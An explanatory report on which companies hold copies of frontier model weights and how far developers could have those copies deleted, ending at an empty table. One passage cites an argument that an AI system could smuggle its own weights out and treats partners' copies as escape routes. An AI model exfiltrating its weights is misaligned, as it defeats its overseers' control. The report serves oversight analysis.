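# Who else holds copies of frontier AI model weights, and could the developer have them deleted?

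## What does it mean to hold a copy of a model's weights?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system about as capable as any in existence when it appears. Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The company that trains a model is its developer. Training leaves the developer with computer files that contain the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.

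Others besides the developer also have such files. Cloud companies keep copies so that they can sell access to the models. Some businesses run models in their own buildings, some investors have licences to use the weights, and government agencies run models on their own networks. A holder is anyone other than the developer who has a copy on their systems. A developer may later want a holder's copy deleted because the model has turned out to be dangerous or the partnership has ended. Whether it could have the copy deleted depends first on what the holder physically has and can do with it, and then on contracts, courts and technology.

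### What the files are and what it takes to run them

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), in a report on openly released models, defined weights as numerical values that a model has learned during training to achieve an objective its developers specified. An IBM explainer compares GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model on which the first ChatGPT was built, to 577 spreadsheets in which every cell contains one small number, typically between −1 and 1. Software turns a user's question into numbers, which pass through the spreadsheets in a set order, and the arithmetic produces the reply. The numbers in the cells no longer change by the time the model ships. *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* (The Decoder, 2024) quotes OpenAI's description of weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

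The files do nothing by themselves. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), a person with the weights would still need computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers enter which calculation. RAND thought that an outsider might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In practice a holder also wants software that carries out the plan on particular chips. Such software is public for openly released models, while the developer of a closed model hands it over. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says in its *Data protection* documentation that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's "inference and training software" into its own accounts (inference means running a finished model).

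Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited a reported $78 million in training costs for GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) for running a model. Both figures are old, but the gap between them explains why a copy is worth having.

A copy works as well as the original because copying a file reproduces every number exactly, and the same numbers in the same calculation make the same model. For example, in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was already offering K3 from seven providers, most at Moonshot's own price. Customers evidently no longer needed Moonshot's machines, though equal prices do not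 prove equal quality. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. One free program for serving models failed because of a memory bug, but another worked.

A holder does not get the developer's next model or the knowledge of how to train one. A later RAND report notes that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas research insights are in code, documents and people's heads. NTIA warned that people who have the weights can train them further and remove a model's safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor what they do. That warning was about public release, but a business partner with full access to readable files has the same technical ability, and only its contract and its own interests restrain it.

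### How large the files are, and how many copies exist

Engineers measure a model by its number of parameters, which for present purposes are the same thing as weights. The size of the files is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up:

- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Two bytes record each parameter more precisely than one, but developers often round parameters to save memory, some to half a byte. Actual file sizes are fairly close to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists an earlier Moonshot model of about a trillion parameters at roughly 2 terabytes in its two-byte version and 594 gigabytes in its half-byte version. The half-byte version would be 500 gigabytes if every parameter took exactly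 half a byte. It is probably larger because such formats keep some parameters at higher precision.

The parameter count is a poor guide to file size because models differ in how many bytes they use per parameter. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) lists the sizes of officially released files. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion and takes up about 893 gigabytes. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, fewer than half as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but takes up about 756 gigabytes because it uses around one byte per parameter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their best models. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. Files of one or two terabytes fit on a single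 ordinary disk drive.

Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. The chips must hold the weights and also, according to Yuan and colleagues, intermediate results and a running record of the text so far. For Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, stored at one byte per parameter, vLLM's guide *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* gives 16 chips as the smallest deployment that can handle long texts on a common type of hardware.

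A group of sixteen chips can serve a limited number of users at once, so an operator with many customers loads the same weights onto many groups. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights sit in a few tightly managed clusters during training, while they are still changing, but once the model goes into service, operators replicate them across rented machines and keep them loaded for long periods. Moonshot reports that *Checkpoint-engine*, its tool for replacing the weights on running machines, updates Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. At 16 chips to a copy, 2,000 chips would hold 125 complete copies in working memory.

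Operators serve customers from several regions to shorten delays and to satisfy laws on where data may go, and each region needs its own stored copy for its machines to load. AWS, for example, has a separate account for each developer in every region where it sells models this way. Backups and versions of the same model at different precisions add more copies. RAND argued that the size of the weights makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. That is a fair point about copies leaving a data centre over the internet, but size hardly slows copying within one. At full rate, a link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed that Yuan and colleagues assume between servers, carries a terabyte in 20 seconds.

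### Who controls a copy

Control over a copy has four parts: storing the files, holding the decryption keys, administering the machines, and having the legal right to use the model. These parts can be split among different organisations.

Whoever owns the disks can keep the files, move them or destroy them. But the files may be of little use if the developer has encrypted the weights, because they can't be read without the key. The Decoder reports that in 2024 OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they are loaded and letting only authorised chips decrypt them. Under a scheme like that, a company could store a model for years without being able to run it. Whoever held the keys could also make the stored copy useless by destroying the keys, as long as nobody had kept a decrypted version.

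Administering the machines means being able to start and stop programs, copy files and decide who may log in. A compute supplier rents out machines on which the developer runs its own model. According to Jain and colleagues, the developer then controls the software, while the supplier owns the servers and the wiring between them. This division is not always clear. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI in 2024 relied for sign-in on Azure Entra ID, a product of Microsoft, which was also its cloud supplier. A reselling cloud runs the developer's model itself and sells access to it. AWS, for example, does this in accounts that it owns and operates and that developers cannot access.

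The legal right to use a model comes from a licence, which applies on stated terms and for a stated time. Under the Kimi K3 licence, as Willison reports, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Without that agreement, the company could download the files and run them on its own machines but would have no right to charge for the answers. Conversely, an investor may have a licence to a model but not yet have received its files.

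On-premises deployment, in which the model runs in the customer's own building, divides control in another way. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude models could now run inside customers' data centres. The customer supplies space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. The chips need the weights to run the model, so the weights must be in the building at least while it runs. Amazon did not state whether the files remain there permanently or who has the keys.

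| Kind of holder | Who stores the files | Who has the decryption keys | Who administers the machines | Holder's legal right to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplier | The supplier, on hardware it owns | Mostly not public; the developer controls access to the software | The developer runs the software, the supplier maintains the hardware | Usually none beyond hosting; contracts mostly not public |
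| Reselling cloud | The cloud company | Not public | The cloud company | May run the model and sell access; terms mostly not public |
| On-premises customer | Machines in the customer's building, at least while the model runs; permanent storage not public | Not public | AWS, in Amazon's arrangement | May use the model as a service; terms mostly not public |
| Investor with a licence | The investor, if the developer has delivered the files | Not public | The investor, where it runs the model itself | Use within the licence; full terms mostly not public |
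| Government agency | The agency or a contractor; details mostly not public | Not public | Mostly not public | Use under a contract; terms mostly not public |

Microsoft is the best-known case of an investor holding a copy. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as writing in October 2023 that it distributed its proprietary and unreleased weights to nobody outside the company except Microsoft. Copies on classified government networks are the hardest to learn anything about. For all five kinds of holder, the biggest gap in the public record is who has the keys. A developer might be able to disable a copy without the holder's help if it alone had the keys, but it would have to ask the holder if it had handed them over.

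### Stopping, withdrawing and deleting

News reports often speak of companies "shutting down" a model, which can mean any of three things. One is that the company stops running the model. The weights are lost from the chips' working memory when the power goes off or other data overwrites them, but the files remain on disk, and an administrator can load them again.

Withdrawing a model ends people's access to it, but the weights continue to exist. A developer may close its own service, or a cloud company may drop the model from its catalogue, and neither step need affect the other's copy. Retirement, the decision to stop offering an ageing model, normally leads to withdrawal. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long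 as the company exists, partly so that it could make past models available again. That promise was in force when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number, but calls preserving the weights a "small and low-cost first step". A company therefore has a continuing financial reason to withdraw old models but almost no financial reason to delete their weights.

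Deletion means erasing every copy of the weights that a holder has, including backups. After a public release, a developer has no realistic way to achieve this. NTIA observed that developers cannot withdraw access once people have downloaded the weights, even if the original host removes the files. The French developer Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer that has shared weights only with a few business partners is much better placed, because it knows who they are and has contracts with them. But it still has to get them to delete the weights in every region, along with every converted version and backup, on machines that it often cannot inspect.

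A developer that wants to eliminate a dangerous model must therefore do more than delete the copies on its own servers. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Anthropic's promise to keep retired models because some future model might be too dangerous to keep, since outsiders could steal the weights or an AI system could smuggle them out. He argues that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case. If he is right about the danger, each partner's copy is another place from which the model could escape, and deleting Anthropic's own files would not remove those copies. One intact copy is enough to fulfil the promise, so Anthropic could ask every partner to delete a model and still keep its word. Partners' copies would matter to preservation mainly if Anthropic lost its own files or went out of business. The promise does not cover partners' copies or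 the years after the company's end.

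## How do cloud companies hold the models they sell?

Cloud companies hold copies of frontier models either because they resell the models or because they supply the developer with computing power. Amazon and Google do both for Anthropic, so each may hold several copies of the same Claude model under different arrangements. A developer can erase files on machines it administers itself, but it has to ask a reseller to erase the reseller's copy.

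### Amazon Bedrock

Businesses can use models from Anthropic and other developers through Bedrock, an AWS service. Amazon, which also owns a large stake in Anthropic, sells Claude to its business customers this way (Fortune, 2026). The customer sends a request to Bedrock, and the model runs on AWS's machines to produce the response.

After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes what its documentation calls a "deep copy" of the developer's software in regional model deployment accounts. The Bedrock team runs these accounts, and developers cannot enter them.

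In programming, a deep copy is a complete duplicate that does not depend on the original. If AWS uses the term in that sense, Bedrock would keep working even if a developer deleted the files it had delivered. AWS's description mentions "inference and training software" but not weights, though AWS could not run the model without them. The training software is probably there because Bedrock lets customers adjust some models to their own data. Each adjustment produces new weights derived from the developer's, and a thorough deletion would have to deal with those too.

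The arrangement is meant to protect customers' privacy. AWS explains that because developers cannot get into the accounts, they cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* gives customers the same assurance and adds that their requests stay on AWS's network. A bank that wants Claude to read confidential documents has good reason to insist on this. But the same restriction keeps Anthropic away from its own weights, so it cannot see which files are in the accounts or erase any of them.

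If Anthropic asked AWS to delete a model, AWS would have to stop the machines running it, clear the deployment account in every region, and find and delete any backups, along with the files Anthropic originally delivered if AWS had kept them. Anthropic could confirm that AWS had withdrawn the model by sending requests to Bedrock as an ordinary customer and seeing them fail. But the requests would fail whether AWS had erased the files or only stopped offering the model, so Anthropic would have to take AWS's word that the files were deleted unless its contract gave it a right to inspect.

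According to the documentation, only AWS can delete its copies of Anthropic's models. It might well agree to do so if Anthropic asked. Its contract with Anthropic may require it to, and other developers would be slower to hand over their models if AWS kept one against its developer's wishes.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

In a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic calls Claude the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds: AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A cloud company can list a model in its catalogue without running it, so the three companies don't necessarily hold Claude in the same way.

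Google Cloud sells Claude as a managed service, so customers send requests without setting up a machine. The model runs on Google's infrastructure, so copies of the weights must be there. Calling the service "managed" does not establish whether Anthropic's staff can access those copies. If they cannot, Anthropic is in the same position as with Bedrock and has to ask Google to delete them.

Microsoft has sold models under both kinds of arrangement. It runs OpenAI's models itself in Azure, so OpenAI cannot remove a model from there by closing its own service. But when Microsoft began selling Claude through Azure in November 2025, Anthropic operated the model and Microsoft provided access and billing. A cloud company does not need a copy of the weights to sell a model on those terms. Anthropic could end the service and delete the files behind it without Microsoft's help.

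However, Anthropic has since committed to buying computing power from Microsoft, and running a Claude model on those machines would put a copy of its weights in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft would then supply the computing power for a model that it also sells.

### Renting machines from a competitor

Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus recorded an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, until May 2029. SpaceX develops language models that compete with Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so when Anthropic runs Claude in those clusters, the model's weights are in a competitor's buildings.

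Anthropic has more power over the copies on SpaceX's disks than over the ones in Bedrock. If Anthropic controls the software, as a compute supplier's customer usually does, it could delete its files without asking SpaceX. But it could not easily rule out that SpaceX had made a copy, since SpaceX owns the disks and its technicians have physical access to them.

Anthropic and SpaceX have changed the terms for ending their agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings. Under the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, either side could leave on 90 days' notice and could first give that notice in about August 2026. Anthropic's October prospectus describes two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either side may first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March 2027 under the other,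 so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. A later Anthropic filing put the maximum spending at $120.5 billion through 2029, as 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reported on 10 November.

Ninety days is plenty of time to erase a few terabytes of files. But if SpaceX suddenly shut Anthropic out of the machines during a dispute, SpaceX would keep any weights still on the disks, and Anthropic could no longer erase them itself. SpaceX could read them unless Anthropic had encrypted them and kept the keys. The agreements may cover this case, but SpaceX left them out of its filings. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX based its argument for omitting them on the short exit period.

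The machines Anthropic rents may also hold models that no reselling cloud has received. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, so about four fifths of that spending went on work towards future models. Anthropic's funding announcement calls AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Some of the copies on suppliers' machines are therefore probably unfinished or unreleased models. If one of them proved dangerous before release, the copies to delete would be on those rented machines, because Bedrock would not yet have received the model.

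No complete public list of these suppliers exists. Kahn names Nscale and Lambda as well as the larger companies. Cape Fear Advisors found that a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The chip designer Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about chip financing but wrote only "a customer" in the matching filing. Anthropic must know where it has put its weights, but an outsider who counted holders from company filings would miss some.

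Anthropic is also starting to lease chips and buildings, which changes who can access its weights. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. It also describes a 20-year lease of a data centre campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. When a developer runs leased chips in a leased building, there may be no cloud company administrators who can access its weights. The developer still has to wipe any leased equipment before returning it.

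### How much the developer depends on its partners

A developer has to consider both its technical power over a copy and what it would lose by quarrelling with the company that holds it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed how much Anthropic depends on such companies. Anthropic filed this prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026.

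According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These are the catalogues through which cloud companies sell other firms' products. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives the same share for January to September, but the half-year is likelier, because the accounts in the October filing run to the end of June. Figures for earlier years come from a draft that Reuters obtained, which 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, summarised in Chinese. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, lists total revenue. Multiplying the two gives the sales that passed through the clouds:

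| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud companies | Sales through cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | about $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The 48% measures sales, not how much of Claude's work partners' copies do. A cloud company can sell Claude through its marketplace while Anthropic runs the model itself, as Microsoft did at first.

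Anthropic's accounting could mislead a reader on the same point. 龙 reports that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as its own revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, because it considers itself the one that sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The dispute is about which company is responsible to the customer, and a company can be the seller for accounting purposes without being able to log in to the account where its model runs.

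Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar from these sales in 2025, or $351 million in all. At the same rate, cloud companies would have earned about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025, according to 龙, 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic was due to arrive through Amazon and Google.

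Anthropic depends on the same companies for computing power. Kahn reports that it has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI division and Microsoft, and must pay much of that regardless of how much computing it uses. EconoTimes puts the AWS commitment alone at a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The prospectus also describes these partners as competitors. According to 龙, it warns that relying on so few of them may create conflicts of interest and harm Anthropic's access to computing power.

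OpenAI has been in a similar position. According to press reports on its audited 2025 accounts, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and also an investor.

These figures suggest that AWS would delete an old model much more readily than a current one. If Anthropic asked AWS to erase a model that few customers still used, AWS would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Erasing a current model would interrupt a large part of both companies' sales, and AWS would have to answer to its own customers. If AWS then delayed, Anthropic would be pressing a claim against the company that supplies much of its computing power and collects much of its income. AWS wants the next Claude model, which gives Anthropic strong leverage. That is probably enough to settle routine requests, but it would help much less if the two companies were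 already ending their partnership.

The contracts that would answer this question are mostly not public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, two office leases and a credit agreement. His list includes no contract for a cloud company to resell or host Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. SEC rules allow this for private information that is not material to investors.

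The filing does not disclose what a cloud company must do with the weights when it stops selling Claude. Its disclosures about ending contracts concern money and computing capacity. They include the notice periods for SpaceX and a warning that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

### When a model retires

Developers and the cloud companies that resell their models publish dates on which they will stop offering older models, and the dates often differ. Anthropic ended its own service for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, but Amazon scheduled it to stay on Bedrock until March 2026, about four months longer. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's date was in February 2026 and Amazon's was at the end of April, about two months later.

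During the gap, AWS still needed working weights for a model that Anthropic no longer sold directly, so retirement by the developer evidently does not disable the cloud's copy. The two companies presumably agreed on the later dates, which give customers time to test a replacement. A developer that had found a dangerous flaw could not wait for those dates and would need the cloud company to withdraw the model at once.

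A cloud company has a model's weights up to the model's retirement date, because it is still running the model. The date doesn't show what happens to the weights afterward. The company may erase them, or it may keep them in case a large customer needs more time or an auditor wants to reproduce an old result. It could also keep them because nobody told it to delete them.

Even the developer sometimes keeps a model in use after retiring it. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its own app. Someone who saw only the retirement notice could have concluded that the model was gone.

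### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve its models' weights binds only Anthropic. Only a contract with Anthropic could require a partner such as AWS or Google to keep or delete a retired model's files.

The promise may still depend on partners' machines. Kahn points out that cloud companies own the data centres where Anthropic's models run. Anthropic has not published where it stores its archive of old weights, but some or all of it may well be on rented storage. If so, the archive and the resale copy of a model such as Opus 3 could be in the same cloud company's data centres, with the archive in an account that Anthropic controls and the resale copy in one that it cannot enter.

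A deletion request would have to distinguish between the two. If Anthropic told AWS to erase everything it had of a certain model, AWS could take that to include Anthropic's own archive, and erasing the archive would break the promise. If the request covered only the Bedrock accounts, the archive would survive, but so would any copies on machines that Anthropic rents from AWS to run the model itself. Anthropic would have to find and erase those copies.

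## Which copies sit in customers' own data centres?

AWS also installs machines in its customers' buildings. AWS AI Factories, a service that AWS and Anthropic announced on 2 December 2026, puts Claude there. Deleting those copies also involves the customer, who controls the door, the power and the network cable. How much the customer could obstruct a deletion depends on who runs the machines and whether the machines are connected to an outside network.

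### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

An AI Factory is a set of AWS machines in a data centre that the customer owns or leases. When Amazon launched the service in December 2025, it compared each installation to "a private AWS Region", a small version of one of its own cloud sites. The customer supplies space and power, as well as cooling, according to Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026). AWS supplies the chips, storage and networking. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the customer provides the hardware, but AWS's description and Sabah's report contradict this.

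The customer's staff use Claude through Bedrock, as they would in the cloud, but the model runs in the customer's data centre. They can choose which AWS accounts may use the installation, but AWS lets only its own personnel operate the infrastructure and services.

Wheatley lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. AWS offers OpenAI models on the same terms, though its product page doesn't name them. They may include models whose weights OpenAI has released publicly, and removing a customer's copy of one of those would achieve little. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes the models on offer as proprietary, so at least some of them are probably closed.

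Amazon named three organisations that are "looking to bring Claude on-premises": the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley reports that Akbank is already using the service. Sabah says only that Akbank uses Claude, which it could be doing through the ordinary cloud. It is safer to follow Amazon's wording and describe Akbank as looking to bring Claude on-premises.

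Customers' data centres may hold very few copies of Claude so far. AWS estimates that installing an AI Factory takes three to six months once the data centre is ready, so a customer who ordered one on the day of the announcement could not expect it before March 2027. Customers who already had an AI Factory could get Claude sooner, but neither company has said how many such customers there are.

The sites can be very large. AWS is building one for HUMAIN, a Saudi company, in a data centre that will have up to 150,000 AI chips. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says it will serve global as well as local demand. Amazon has not said whether Claude will run there.

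### Who controls the copy in an AI Factory?

The customer houses the hardware, but nobody has shown that it controls the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, reviewed Amazon's and Anthropic's announcements and found no statement about who owns the weights, and nothing to suggest that a customer could take them away. In his account, AWS and Anthropic keep control even though the hardware is on the customer's premises. For the purpose of deletion, AWS is the holder, because it runs the systems that store the weights.

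AWS promises that even its own staff cannot see what customers do with the models, and says they have no way to log in to the underlying machines or read their memory. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a speech that "not even Amazon employees can access your data" (reported in Albertson, 2026, *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic*).

The promise is about customers' data, but the weights are in the same memory while the model runs. A barrier that kept AWS's technicians out of that memory would probably keep the customer's technicians out too. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon calls Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware behind the promise, one of the reasons Anthropic allowed Claude into customers' buildings. Amazon may have had this protection of the weights in mind. Cornelißen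 found no independent audit of the barrier.

AWS can still manage machines that its staff cannot log in to. Each AI Factory is linked to a nearby AWS Region, and customers reach it through that Region's ordinary control panel. Business Quarter points out that the installation therefore isn't independent of the public cloud, even though the model runs on site.

If Anthropic wanted a model removed, it would presumably go through these steps:

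1. Anthropic asks AWS to remove the model from every AI Factory that has it.
2. AWS withdraws the model, so that requests to it fail.
3. AWS erases the files from the installation's storage, either over the link or by sending a technician.
4. AWS tells Anthropic that it has finished.

AWS has not published such a procedure, but if it works roughly like this, the customer would only have to leave the power and the connection on. Anthropic might not deal with the customer directly, since AWS advertises that AI Factory customers get access to models without negotiating separate agreements with each developer.

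A customer determined to keep the model could unplug the link and turn the technicians away. The files would stay on the disks, but the customer's staff could not log in to the machines as administrators, and they might not be able to read the files if AWS had encrypted them. It's unclear whether the model would keep answering questions. It would stop almost at once if the software has to check with the Region before accepting a request; otherwise it might run until something broke. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running an AI Factory with no connection.

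The announcements also omit what happens when a customer leaves. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*, a blog post for IT departments, advises customers to ask AWS what happens to the hardware and who decides when an old version of Claude is retired. AWS would probably remove or wipe its machines at the end of a contract, since it has its own reasons not to leave them behind. Until then, a retired model could stay on an installation's disks after it disappears from the catalogue, as it could in AWS's own data centres.

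### Gemini on machines with no connection

Google sells its closed Gemini models to customers who will not accept an outside connection. Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building, and its air-gapped version never connects to Google or the internet. Google announced in April 2025 that Gemini models would run on this system, and made them generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025. The first customers it named included the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and government agencies in Singapore.

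The customer can use Gemini but is not supposed to be able to read its weights. Google says the servers support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chips process it. If Google uses this to protect the model as well as the customer's data, a technician who stole a disk probably couldn't use anything on it.

Google has much less control over this copy than AWS has over one in an AI Factory. It cannot send commands to the machines, so it can't even withdraw the model remotely. Someone has to go into the building, stop the model and erase the files. Google then has to rely on that person's report, because it cannot query the machines to check whether the model still responds.

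Depending on the contract, either Google's own staff or a partner runs the installation. In Luxembourg, for example, a joint venture called Clarence operates a disconnected version of Google's cloud. Google needs the customer to allow access to the machines, and if a partner runs them, it needs the partner's help too.

An air-gapped copy can also survive even if nobody refuses to delete it. When Google retires a version of Gemini, that version stops running in Google's own cloud on the announced date, but a copy in an isolated data centre keeps working until someone brings in a replacement and removes the old files. A customer who has spent months testing that version for sensitive work may be in no hurry to replace it.

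### Customers who run the weights themselves

Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere give some business customers the weights and let them run the models. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 for research and other non-commercial use, but required companies to buy a licence to run the model commercially on their own machines. When it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it did not publish the weights, but said businesses could host the model themselves on four or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

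Cohere released Command A in March 2025 on terms like those for Mistral Large 2. Anyone could download the weights for non-commercial use, but businesses had to arrange a commercial licence. Cohere said the model needed only two GPUs, which would let companies run it even if they couldn't house an AI Factory.

These customers control nearly everything that AWS or Google controls in the other two designs. Their administrators can start the model, copy its files to a second server and include them in the nightly backup. They can also train adjusted versions of it on their company's documents. Unless the software includes a licence check, the model will run for as long as the hardware does. The developer, and even the customer, may not know how many copies there are.

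Mistral would have to ask a customer to find and erase every copy of Medium 3 it holds. The licence's termination clause can require the customer to do so, but Mistral could not delete the copies itself. Deletion would achieve little for a model like Large 2 or Command A, because the customer, or anyone else, could already have downloaded the same weights from the internet. Ending the licence would remove the customer's right to use such a model commercially, but the model would stay in circulation.

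Some customers want to be able to keep running a model without its supplier. Cornelißen argues that a company that needs to carry on if its supplier refuses or is forbidden to continue has to use open models, since an AI Factory cannot give it that assurance. Сизов attributes Anthropic's decision to offer Claude on-premises to the same preference, saying that companies were adopting open models they could run on their own hardware and that AI Factories let a closed model compete there. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic reaches these customers without giving them control of the weights.

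### Apple's models based on Gemini

Apple may be the largest company to run another developer's model on its own servers, but Apple and the developer, Google, have disclosed little about how. In a joint statement in January 2026, they announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers for requests too demanding for a phone.

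Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, and that the model would run on Apple's servers. At one or two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 1.2 to 2.4 terabytes.

The joint statement does not establish that Apple has the original Gemini weights. "Based on" could mean that Google trained a special version for Apple, that Apple trained Google's weights further, or that Apple used Gemini's answers to train a model of its own. In the first two cases, Apple's servers would hold weights that came from Google. In the third, they would hold only weights Apple had trained itself, and Google would have a much weaker claim to have them deleted.

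In any of these cases, Google would need Apple to erase the weights, because Apple runs the servers. If Apple has also put Gemini-based models on its phones, it would have to replace them through a software update, and phones that never install the update would keep the old model. Neither company has published terms for ending the arrangement.

### The Mistral leak of January 2024

Mistral had already lost control of a model through a customer. In late January 2024, someone using the name Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The uploaded versions were compressed, or "quantized", and the largest was under 50 gigabytes. Users noticed that the model answered much like Mistral's commercial models, and some read "Miqu" as short for "Mistral quantized".

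Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. He blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said Mistral had made the model quickly, by further training Meta's openly available Llama 2, so that it could start working with a few selected customers. He called the model old and said the leaked version had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from.

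Mistral responded mildly, with Mensch suggesting on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Mistral had better models by then and the leak served as a kind of advertisement, so he could be relaxed about it. A developer whose best model had leaked would presumably have fought harder, but it would have had no better chance of getting the model back.

By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, people had been downloading the files for days, so Mistral was in no better a position than if it had released them publicly. Users converted the files into other formats and merged the model with others to make new ones. Mistral might have learned from a watermark which customer the files came from, but not where all the other copies were.

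Even full cooperation from the customer would have made no difference. If Mensch's account is right, an employee with access to the files uploaded them without the company having decided to break its agreement. Every self-hosting customer has employees with such access, and a developer who chooses trustworthy companies still cannot vet all of those employees. In an AI Factory or an air-gapped Gemini installation, the customer's staff should have no readable files to upload if the hardware protection works.

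### How far each design depends on the customer

The copies below are ranked by how much help the developer would need from the customer to remove them, from least to most. The ranking assumes that AWS, or whichever company operates the machines, is willing to act. It is partly inference, because none of these companies has published a procedure for removing a model from a customer's building.

| Rank | Design | Who would erase the copy | What the developer needs from the customer |
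|---|---|---|---|
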